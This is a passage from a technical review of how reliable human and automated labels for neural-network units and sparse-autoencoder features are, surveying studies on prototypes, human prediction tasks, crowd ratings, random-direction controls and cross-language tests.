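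Random sampling won't help if two properties always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that without further assumptions, training a sparse autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that are always present at the same time. A person reading examples has the same difficulty. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to a hospital's markings on the film. If every marked film in the collection shows an opaque lung and no other film does, the labels "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" have the same precision and recall. Telling them apart requires finding a marked film of a clear lung, or erasing the marking and running the model again.

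The overlap doesn't need to be complete to mislead a labeller. If 95 percent of the films that activate the neuron show both properties, even a random sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance of containing no exception. A labeller faces the same kind of choice with Sharma's landing-gear feature, whose top examples all came from one type of aircraft.

A corpus can also lack the inputs that would show that a label is wrong. The Pythia neuron that fires on "return" in Go code but not in other languages would look like a general "return" neuron in a corpus of Go code. Testing that label on new passages from the same corpus wouldn't expose the error, because the neuron would fire nearly every time the word appeared. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related problem in the language model BERT, where one unit's top examples suggested different patterns in different collections of text.

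Sometimes the examples have no real pattern, and the reader finds one anyway. Suppose a reader looks at ten random passages and accepts any property that at least eight of them share. A property that 30 percent of all passages have has only a 0.16 percent chance of passing. But a reader can notice many properties, including subject, tone, grammar, punctuation and the kind of document. Among 1,000 properties, each as common as this, an average of 1.6 will pass by chance.

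*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such errors to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. A similar correction is hard to apply to labels, since nobody records how many descriptions a labeller considered and rejected.

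Several labels may also fit equally well, as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" nearly did for the scene classifier's unit. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied explanations of whole networks small enough for them to list every candidate. They found many incompatible explanations that predicted a network's behaviour and matched its internal states. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in pre-trained language models, more than one group of neurons can be enough to produce the same behaviour. Neither result is about labels for single units, but both make it less safe to assume that a label that fits well is the only one that does.

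Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same evidence, since one could judge an explanation by how useful it is for prediction or control. For labels, it matters only if the competing labels disagree about inputs that the user is likely to meet.

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels for each unit. They redraw the dataset at random 100 times, label the unit each time and keep just enough of the most frequent labels to cover at least 95 of the runs. On an image network, Network Dissection, which takes account of where in the picture a unit fires, gave fairly stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". A large set is a useful warning, but a small set doesn't prove that the label is right, because every redrawn dataset consists of the same pictures. If all the marked X-rays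 in the original show opaque lungs, they do in all 100 redrawn datasets too.

### Untested intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers rely too much on untested intuitions. A striking picture produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, and, like a Rorschach test, it can confirm what the researcher already believed. They think that pictures of a unit's preferred inputs encourage researchers to assume that the picture represents how the unit behaves, that the unit is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, and that the unit represents how the network behaves.

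The image that a program finds when it searches for a neuron's ideal input may not represent what the neuron responds to. In an example by the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. The program may produce a plain grey square, because the average of all noise images is grey and can be the single most probable image, even though almost no noise image looks like it. In an image with 10,000 independent pixels, practically all the probability lies in a thin shell far from the average.

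The example is a much weaker argument against prototypes, which are real images. If the neuron activates more strongly on more probable images, the strongest example among 100,000 noise images of that size would be only about 3 percent fainter than usual, so a person would still see static and label the neuron correctly. Prototypes mislead when the unit also fires on a different kind of thing, as with topics A and B.

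Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments on the other two assumptions, which concern the unit's role in the network. In one study of image classifiers, units that responded selectively to one class were no more important to accuracy than units with confusing responses, and perhaps less. Another study found that removing a language model's "sentiment neuron" hardly affected how well the model detected sentiment. But a study of linguistic features found that removing selective units did more damage than removing others. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that removing one unit from a trained network is a limited test, because the network learned its task with that unit present. None of these experiments shows that the labels described the units' inputs wrongly.

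They mainly recommend turning intuitions into predictions that could fail. In their example, if selectivity in single neurons is necessary for accuracy, removing neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective neurons. The label "A" in the invented case can be tested in the same way, because it implies that the unit should fire on new passages about A. Someone who tried 20 such passages would see it fire on about four. This test takes a few minutes and requires no theory of the network. The argument is therefore a strong reason to test labels, but it gives no estimate of how many would fail.

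### Structure in the data that the model doesn't use

Even a label that passes every test on inputs might describe something the model doesn't use. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this in a 2025 post, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe statistical patterns in the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Their argument applies to any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation, whether it uses sparse autoencoders or single neurons.

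In the simplest example, a model has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated and never uses the curve. Its activations are still calculated from $x$ and $y$, so a researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may think the model uses it.

As another example, suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features can represent each object with one active feature ("red square") or with two ("red" and "square"). Training rewards having few active features, so the autoencoder will learn the single-feature version. The label "red square" would then have perfect precision and recall, even though no later layer detects red squares.

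In the post's most elaborate example, a layer of 40,000 neurons calculates 80,000 different functions, each spread over ten neurons, and later layers use only one direction from each group of ten. An autoencoder trained on this layer would find many directions within each group but would probably miss the one that later layers use. The directions it found would all tend to be active on inputs that involve the function, so their top examples would seem to share a subject, and a labeller could give each direction a sensible name.

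Several commenters objected that researchers can deal with this by looking beyond the activations. They can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected, or train the autoencoder to favour features that affect the output. Commenters also argued that "red square" is a helpful description for people even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Some thought the title was too strong. The authors agreed that their argument was not conclusive.

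On the main point, though, they replied that anyone who needs information about later computations to find the right features has conceded that the activations alone are not enough. They also doubted that interventions fully solve the problem, because a direction that is only close to one the model uses will also have some effect on the output.

The argument casts more doubt on labels that describe a feature's effect on the output than on labels that describe the input that activates it. "Red square" correctly states when the autoencoder's feature fires, whatever the later layers do. Bricken and colleagues had already applied the commenters' remedy to the Arabic-script feature by removing it and measuring the model's predictions. Their result is good evidence that the feature matters, but it can't establish that the model has exactly this feature and not a close neighbour. The examples in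 the post are thought experiments, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how much anyone can learn about a unit from its most activating input. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that maps an image to a number between 0 and 1. A user knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and both activation values. The user applies some rule $D$ to predict $f(x)$ for every other image.

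One rule needs no insight at all. The user always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, and can never be wrong by more than half the range. The first main theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same type, with the same $x_{\max}$, $x_{\min}$ and extreme values, for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(x) \right| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

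The second theorem shows that the user may not even be able to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two functions can have the same extremes and still differ greatly in between. On the numbers from 0 to 1, $f(x) = x$ and $f'(x) = x^{100}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.9$, the first equals 0.9 and the second about 0.00003. A user who knows only the extremes has to make the same guess for both functions at that point, so the guess will be wrong by at least about 0.45 for one of them.

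Knowing what type of function the unit computes doesn't help much. The negative results hold for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise their error on data, for functions that only ever increase, and for convex functions (which curve upwards everywhere). Among the types that Geirhos and colleagues list, the user can make reliable predictions of every kind only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. A user who knows that the function changes slowly enough can tell which extreme a new activation is closer to, but can't predict its value.

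These theorems do less to undermine labels than they may seem to, because they concern synthetic images and assume that the user sees only two of them, one at each extreme. They also concern the worst case, since a rule fails if it is badly wrong about one image for one possible function. Trained networks may behave much better than this worst case. Geirhos and colleagues also found that synthetic images for a class activate most of the layers in InceptionV1 quite differently from natural images of the same class. This is a reason to distrust synthetic images, but it doesn't apply to prototypes, which are natural images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with dataset examples and using them to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. People who can alter a network can also make both synthetic images and dataset examples misleading while hardly changing the network's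 ordinary behaviour.

Part of the reasoning does apply to prototypes. A list of the 20 strongest passages shows only one thing about the rest of the corpus, which is that no other passage has a higher activation than the twentieth. A unit that fires on the same 200 passages about A, and never on passages about B, would have the same list as the unit in the invented case. A labeller who sees only the list must give both units the same label, though the label's recall is 100 percent for one and 10 percent for the other.

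Guarantees become possible if the examples are a random sample and the question is about average behaviour. Yan and colleagues derive bounds for choosing the best label from a finite list $C$. Applied to a label's recall, with $n$ random examples on which the unit fires, their result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured recall of every label on the list is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

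of its true value. With 1,000 candidate labels and 95 percent confidence, 20 examples give a margin of 51 percentage points, which is almost useless. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 530 examples. It takes only 185 if someone fixes the label beforehand and tests it on fresh examples, because there is then one candidate instead of 1,000. The bound is cautious, so smaller samples will often do. It applies only to inputs like those in the corpus, however, and it doesn't apply to top examples at all, because they aren't a random sample.

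## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response from its top examples

Someone who understands a unit from its top examples should be able to predict how it will respond to new inputs. Since 2020, researchers have tested this mostly on image networks, where a participant can compare a dozen photographs in a few seconds. Most of these experiments measure how much people learn from the top examples, without having anyone write a label. How much people learn limits how good a label they could write.

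### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1, averaging each channel's activation over the whole image. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least. They then picked which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

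The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images. The ten participants chose correctly in 92 percent of trials with photographs, 82 percent with synthetic images, and close to 50 percent with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. The advantage of photographs surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a baseline. Photographs were the better guide to how a unit responds to other photographs, even though the usual argument for synthetic images is that they show more precisely what a unit responds to.

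A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew about image networks. Everyday photographs need no specialist knowledge, though, so this doesn't show that lay people could label units that respond to tissue samples. The number of examples mattered more. Participants' accuracy was 73 percent when they saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones, and 64 percent when they saw a single synthetic image instead.

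The 92 percent is close to a best case because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues chose them this way to find out how much the reference images could help at most. In such a test, participants would be right nearly every time about the invented unit that fires strongly on topic A and more weakly on topic B, even if they never learned about B. The unit's prototypes and the strongly activating option are about A, and the other option is about neither topic.

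Participants can also succeed by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which it's hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating images clearly show that the unit doesn't detect corn, which is enough to solve the task. It proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Accuracy should then fall to 50 percent if the task measures only how well people understand the unit. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the weakly activating images had been important to their choices. But elimination can't be the whole explanation, since people who saw one strongly activating photograph and nothing else were still right 73 percent of the time.

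### Covering part of a photograph

A person may know what kind of photograph activates a unit without knowing which part of the photograph matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether participants could tell which part mattered. They showed each participant two copies of the same strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square covered the place where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other covered the place where it reduced it least. The participant had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

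The results come from 7,350 trials, most by crowd workers and the rest by two of the researchers. Crowd workers were right 60 percent of the time when they saw no reference images, 67 percent when they saw nine synthetic images, and 66 to 67 percent when they saw other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the usefulness of photographs was about 40 percentage points in the 2020 experiment and 6 or 7 in this one.

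Even with those few points, participants did not do much better than a common-sense rule. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63 percent of the time, without any reference images. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

The two tasks produce such different results because they require different knowledge. In the 2020 task, the options differ in almost everything, including subject, colour and background. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. A participant who thinks it responds to dogs will make the same choices as one who has noticed the eyes, since photographs of dogs usually show the eyes too. When the options are two copies of one dog photograph, with the eyes covered in one and the body in the other, only the participant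 who noticed the eyes has good reason to choose correctly. The prototypes do little to show which participant is right, because they nearly always include both the dog and its eyes.

Many labelling projects mark the region that activates the unit, which might help people identify the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues tried something similar by blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch, but accuracy was no better than with ordinary photographs. A patch of that size may still have contained several candidate causes.

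The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the prototypes. In some trials the two squares had fairly similar effects on the activation, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of what the unit responds to. The low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that people had the wrong idea about most units. But it is a reason to trust a label like "dogs" more than "dogs' eyes" if both come from the same whole photographs.

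### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reused the original two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. They tested whether people find units easier to predict in larger and more accurate networks. This could happen if, for example, a larger network had enough units to give each property its own. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

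A tenfold increase in network size and a large gain in the networks' own accuracy did not make units more predictable. With photographs as reference images, people predicted correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks, and did slightly worse on the two newest designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer) than on InceptionV1. All nine networks are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the units of today's models are more predictable.

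The researchers then made the options less extreme for two of the networks but kept the same reference images. They drew the options from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from the 95th and the 85th. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with the less extreme options.

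The invented unit shows how this can happen. Only the strongest 0.2 percent of passages are about A, so one at the 99th percentile is about B. Someone who has seen only passages about A would have to guess. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether their harder task was unfair for a similar reason. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the photographs with weaker activations should involve the same behaviour as those with the strongest. A smooth curve doesn't guarantee this, because a unit's activations on two subjects can overlap and form a single smooth distribution in which the mix of subjects changes gradually from top to bottom.

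Either explanation is a problem for labels based on prototypes. If the unit responds to something else at the 99th percentile, the label is incomplete. If it responds to the same thing less strongly, people did not understand that thing well enough to recognise a milder form of it.

### Replacing the participants with a program

According to the 2023 study, testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried to replace the participants with a measure of image similarity. Their program compares both options with the unit's nine strongest photographs and picks the option with the closest match among them. They also gave each unit an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of its five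 strongest images.

Klindt and colleagues tested the program on the same trials as the 2023 experiment and compared its choices with the participants' choices. For the earlier layers of one network, agreement reached 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program was a poor substitute for human participants in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects rather than textures. They therefore concentrated on an early layer in the rest of their work on image networks. They also applied the measure to recordings from the brains of monkeys and people.

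*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a newer automatic score that correlates well with the human results. According to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of the nine networks.

The 2023 program can do the task by looking only for resemblance, with no description of the unit, so a person could also succeed by matching colours and textures without being able to say what the unit responds to. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes an experiment that relies more explicitly on resemblance, in which participants see a cluster of 24 images from the top or bottom of a unit's range and decide which of two other clusters it matches. One odd example matters less among 24 images, but the task still tests only whether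 a unit's extreme images look alike.

### Writing a label and then predicting with it

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had people write a label and then predict activations on new images. The study used two features of a sparse autoencoder trained on an image network's responses to bird photographs. Participants saw the five photographs that activated a feature most. Each photograph was divided into 16 patches, each scored 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly the feature fired there. Participants described what the patches had in common, then predicted the scores for the patches of ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random.

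The researchers excluded 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Most of the remaining 16 correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water". Their patch scores had an average correlation with the true scores of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. So people can name a feature correctly but predict only moderately well how strongly it fires in each part of an image. One participant reported a clear difference between patches scored 0 and 1, but couldn't tell what separated the higher scores.

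The feature didn't fire on any patch in six of the 20 test photographs. Only seven participants recognised all or nearly all of these cases, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This is weak evidence that a specific label prevents false alarms, which wouldn't show up in a test that used only strongly activating images.

The language model Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88, even though it worked from written captions of the patches. Gemma also tended to predict best on the photographs where the participants did. Across the 14 photographs on which the feature fired somewhere, its accuracy and theirs had a correlation of 0.62. With so few photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

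This design comes much closer to testing a written label than the two-photograph task does. But the person who wrote the label also made the predictions, and may have relied on remembered details of the photographs that the label leaves out. Giving the label to someone who has never seen the prototypes would test the label alone. The researchers also picked the features from those with the strongest activations, and two clear cases can't show how often labels fail across a whole dictionary.

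Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and photograph collection, using Gemma to write the labels and predict the activations. Combinations whose features fired on more similar images did not tend to have more predictive labels, which also casts doubt on image similarity as a shortcut for judging labels.

### Asking people whether a label fits

Rating studies ask people for a judgement instead of a prediction. The simplest ones do not require a label. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at images for each unit and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the unit was interpretable. Two students could both answer "Yes" while thinking of different labels, so even complete agreement would not show that any particular label is right.

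In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked raters about specific labels for units in AlexNet, an early image network, which had been trained to recognise scenes. Their algorithm chooses the concept that best overlaps the regions where a unit fires, and accepts it if the overlap is more than 4 percent of the combined area. Raters then saw 15 images with a unit's strongest patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them.

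| Layer | Units with a human label that raters accepted | Share of those human labels that a second group accepted | Share of the algorithm's labels for the same units that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages exclude every unit without an accepted human label, so they overstate the algorithm's success across a whole layer. In the fifth layer, 71 percent of 194 units is about 138, or 54 percent of the whole layer. The equivalent figure for the first layer is 22 percent. The algorithm did badly there partly because its list had too few colours and textures to describe simple patterns. The human labels weren't entirely reliable either, since a second group of raters rejected between 9 and 24 percent of those the first group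 had accepted, depending on the layer.

Such ratings can reveal that a label doesn't fit the examples, but they can't be used to choose between two labels that both fit, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines". They also provide no evidence about images outside the top 15 or about how removing the unit would change the network's output.

### Ratings that cover the whole range

Because ratings of the top images measure only a label's recall, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), propose an alternative. Raters see a label and a set of images, and select the images that contain the concept. They don't need to know anything about the unit. The researchers then calculate how well the concept's presence tracks the unit's activation across the dataset:

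$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the probability that the image contains the concept, $N$ is the number of images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. The correlation is low if the unit fires on many images without the concept, or if many images with the concept do not activate it.

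For the invented unit, raters who saw only the top examples would accept "A" and reject "B". Over the whole corpus, the correlation with the unit's activation is 0.28 for "A", 0.72 for "B" and 0.75 for "A or B".

Having three people check every image in the dataset is too expensive, at about $600 per label. A small random sample won't work either, because most concepts are rare and the sample might contain no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contained the concept. They mostly showed raters images that strongly activated the unit and were likely to contain the concept, then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. This method gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

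When a concept is rare, raters' mistakes can produce far more false reports than true ones. Crowd workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, that error rate produces roughly 6,500 false reports and only 44 true ones. Even when two raters both report a concept that appears in 1 percent of images, the chance that it's there is only 31 percent. The researchers allowed for this by combining the ratings with SigLIP's estimate for each image. They needed two raters for each of 90 images, at $0.72 per label.

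Oikarinen and colleagues used the method to compare five ways of labelling 200 neurons from two image networks. *Linear Explanations*, which chooses labels using the whole range of activations, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect had 0.16. The other three, including two that use language models to write labels mainly from top images, had about 0.12. They think labels based on top images are often too specific to describe weaker activations. The language models were GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, so current models might do better, but they would have the same problem if they saw only the top images.

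SigLIP helped both to choose the winning method's labels and to evaluate them, which could have biased the result in that method's favour. But the method still came first when the researchers used SigLIP only to select images and left its estimates out of the final ratings.

Correlations this low suggest a short label describes only a small part of what a typical neuron in these networks does. Measurement error is probably not the main reason, because in a trial run with clear concepts such as "lizard", the estimates were typically within about 16 percent of the true correlation. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a label that is simply present or absent can't match every gradation in a neuron's activation, and one concept can't describe everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels from top images to do better for sparse autoencoder features,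 but they did not test this.

The method tests only claims about a unit's input, and it works only for concepts that the raters can recognise. A crowd worker who has never heard of a flap track fairing can't pick out the photographs that contain one. A fair test of Sharma's aircraft labels would therefore need raters who know aircraft, and they would probably expect more than $0.004 an image.

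## Control experiments with other corpora, random directions and untrained networks

Control experiments repeat the labelling procedure where training has produced nothing to label, such as on an arbitrary mixture of neurons or in a network with random weights. They show how often people find a convincing label anyway, which the experiments described so far can't do because they looked at real units in trained networks. If the top examples look just as coherent in the controls as they do for real units, coherence is weak evidence that the network learned the thing the label names.

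### Random directions in image networks

A layer's activations on an image form a list of numbers, and each neuron is one entry in it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared neurons with random directions, which are weighted sums of all the entries with randomly chosen weights. If $\phi(x)$ is the list for image $x$ and $v$ is the list of weights, the activation of the direction is

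$$a_v(x) = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle = \sum_i v_i \, \phi_i(x)$$

Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives back a single neuron.

Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated individual neurons and random directions, using images the network had not seen in training. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. The researchers concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for this kind of inspection, and that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole.

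The evidence for this is a few rows of pictures. Szegedy and colleagues did not report how many directions had coherent top images, or how coherent randomly chosen images would have looked. The images also show only ten digits, so any group of similar images will probably show the same digit and share its strokes.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts are equally easy to find in every direction. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each of its 256 units with a mixture of all of them. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the network as a whole computes exactly what it did before. The rotated layer matched fewer concepts than the original, so concepts are easier to find in some directions than in others. Zhou and colleagues also found a significant drop in both networks they tested.

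The drop seems to depend on the activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that rotation made units less interpretable in an ordinary ResNet-50, another image network, but not in a version without an activation function at the point of measurement. This makes sense because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and without it nothing distinguishes the neurons from other directions.

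A random direction may often pass the visual inspection but fail Network Dissection. The visual inspection only requires that the few images that activate the direction most strongly have something in common, while Network Dissection requires that the regions where it activates overlap with one concept across a whole dataset.

### Four corpora and one neuron

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added the missing comparison with random examples and also changed the corpus. They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 neurons at a single marker token, whose activations researchers often use as a summary of the sentence.

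The top sentences for neuron 221 suggest a clear but different label in each corpus. In the Quora corpus, they ask what a song means, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they begin with a date, and one is about a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone with only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

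To find out how common such patterns are, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length.

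| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The bottom row shows that the annotators weren't just imagining patterns everywhere. The patterns in top-activating sets also covered more of the ten sentences, about 6.8 on average compared with 5.1 in random sets. So the top sentences really did have something in common, but this was as true of random directions as of neurons. (The samples are small enough that a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way could have gone unnoticed.)

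Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Annotators could note several patterns in one set, so this average doesn't only measure disagreement between corpora. Still, the patterns often changed dramatically from one corpus to another.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ in kind from one corpus to another.

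Merging the corpora before ranking would not necessarily help. When the researchers compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every sentence from the other. A merged top ten would then contain nothing from the second corpus, so readers would miss the pattern there. Separate lists for each corpus would show both patterns.

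Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song has an extreme value in some direction, other questions about songs probably do too. The top ten sentences can therefore all come from one group of similar sentences and share a theme, even if the direction has no general connection to it. This would also explain why the top sentences for random directions so often share a theme.

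The researchers tested this explanation by comparing how similar the top sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant overall, but not in two of the four corpora taken separately. Both overlaps are very low, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the effect.

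A few odd sentences also fill many of the top-ten places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. But the patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers removed the most isolated 10 percent.

The third cause is that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

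Some neurons do track a property that holds across corpora. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. For about 1.6 percent of pairs, the trend went in the same direction in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance. But the words that most often showed these consistent trends were ones like "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading ten questions about songs is unlikely to notice that "is" is slightly more common than usual, so top examples are a poor way to discover such a property.

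These results come from one model and mainly one layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem. Each sentence had only one activation per neuron, whereas in current work the labeller usually sees which token made the unit fire, which considerably narrows the possible labels. The figures of 80 and 82 percent are therefore weak evidence about sparse autoencoder features.

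### The same sentence in another language or script

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether labels for such features hold when a text's form changes but its meaning does not. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the language, wording or meaning.

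Karne took 300 sentences from a translation benchmark in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each version had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through the language model Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of the autoencoder's 16,384 features in each layer fired at the last token.

An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it shared an average of 39 percent of the features active on at least one of them, compared with 13 percent for unrelated sentences. Versions of the same Serbian sentence in different scripts shared 73 percent. This suggests that many features respond partly to meaning.

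To test the labels, Karne kept features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels named a topic rather than, for example, a punctuation mark. Claude Sonnet had written these labels for Neuronpedia. If a label fully describes its feature, the feature should fire on every version of the sentence. The table shows how often features failed to fire on a version.

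| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features still respond to the Serbian text, because they did not fire on 77 to 96 percent of unrelated sentences. But at layer 53 they missed more than a third of the Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "musical instruments" fired on a sentence about pushing and pulling a bow in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Labels that Gemini wrote for the same features gave almost the same results.

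The comparison between English and Serbian probably exaggerates the gap, as Karne acknowledges, because the test included only features that had already fired on English and Russian. Recording only the last token is also a problem, since translations often end on different words. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two Serbian scripts in the same way, so the widening gap between the scripts is the more convincing result. Karne suggests that the cause is training data, since English makes up 40 to 45 percent of pages in a large public collection of web text and Serbian less than 0.3 percent. The study did not test this directly, or check whether some more general feature fires in place of the missing one.

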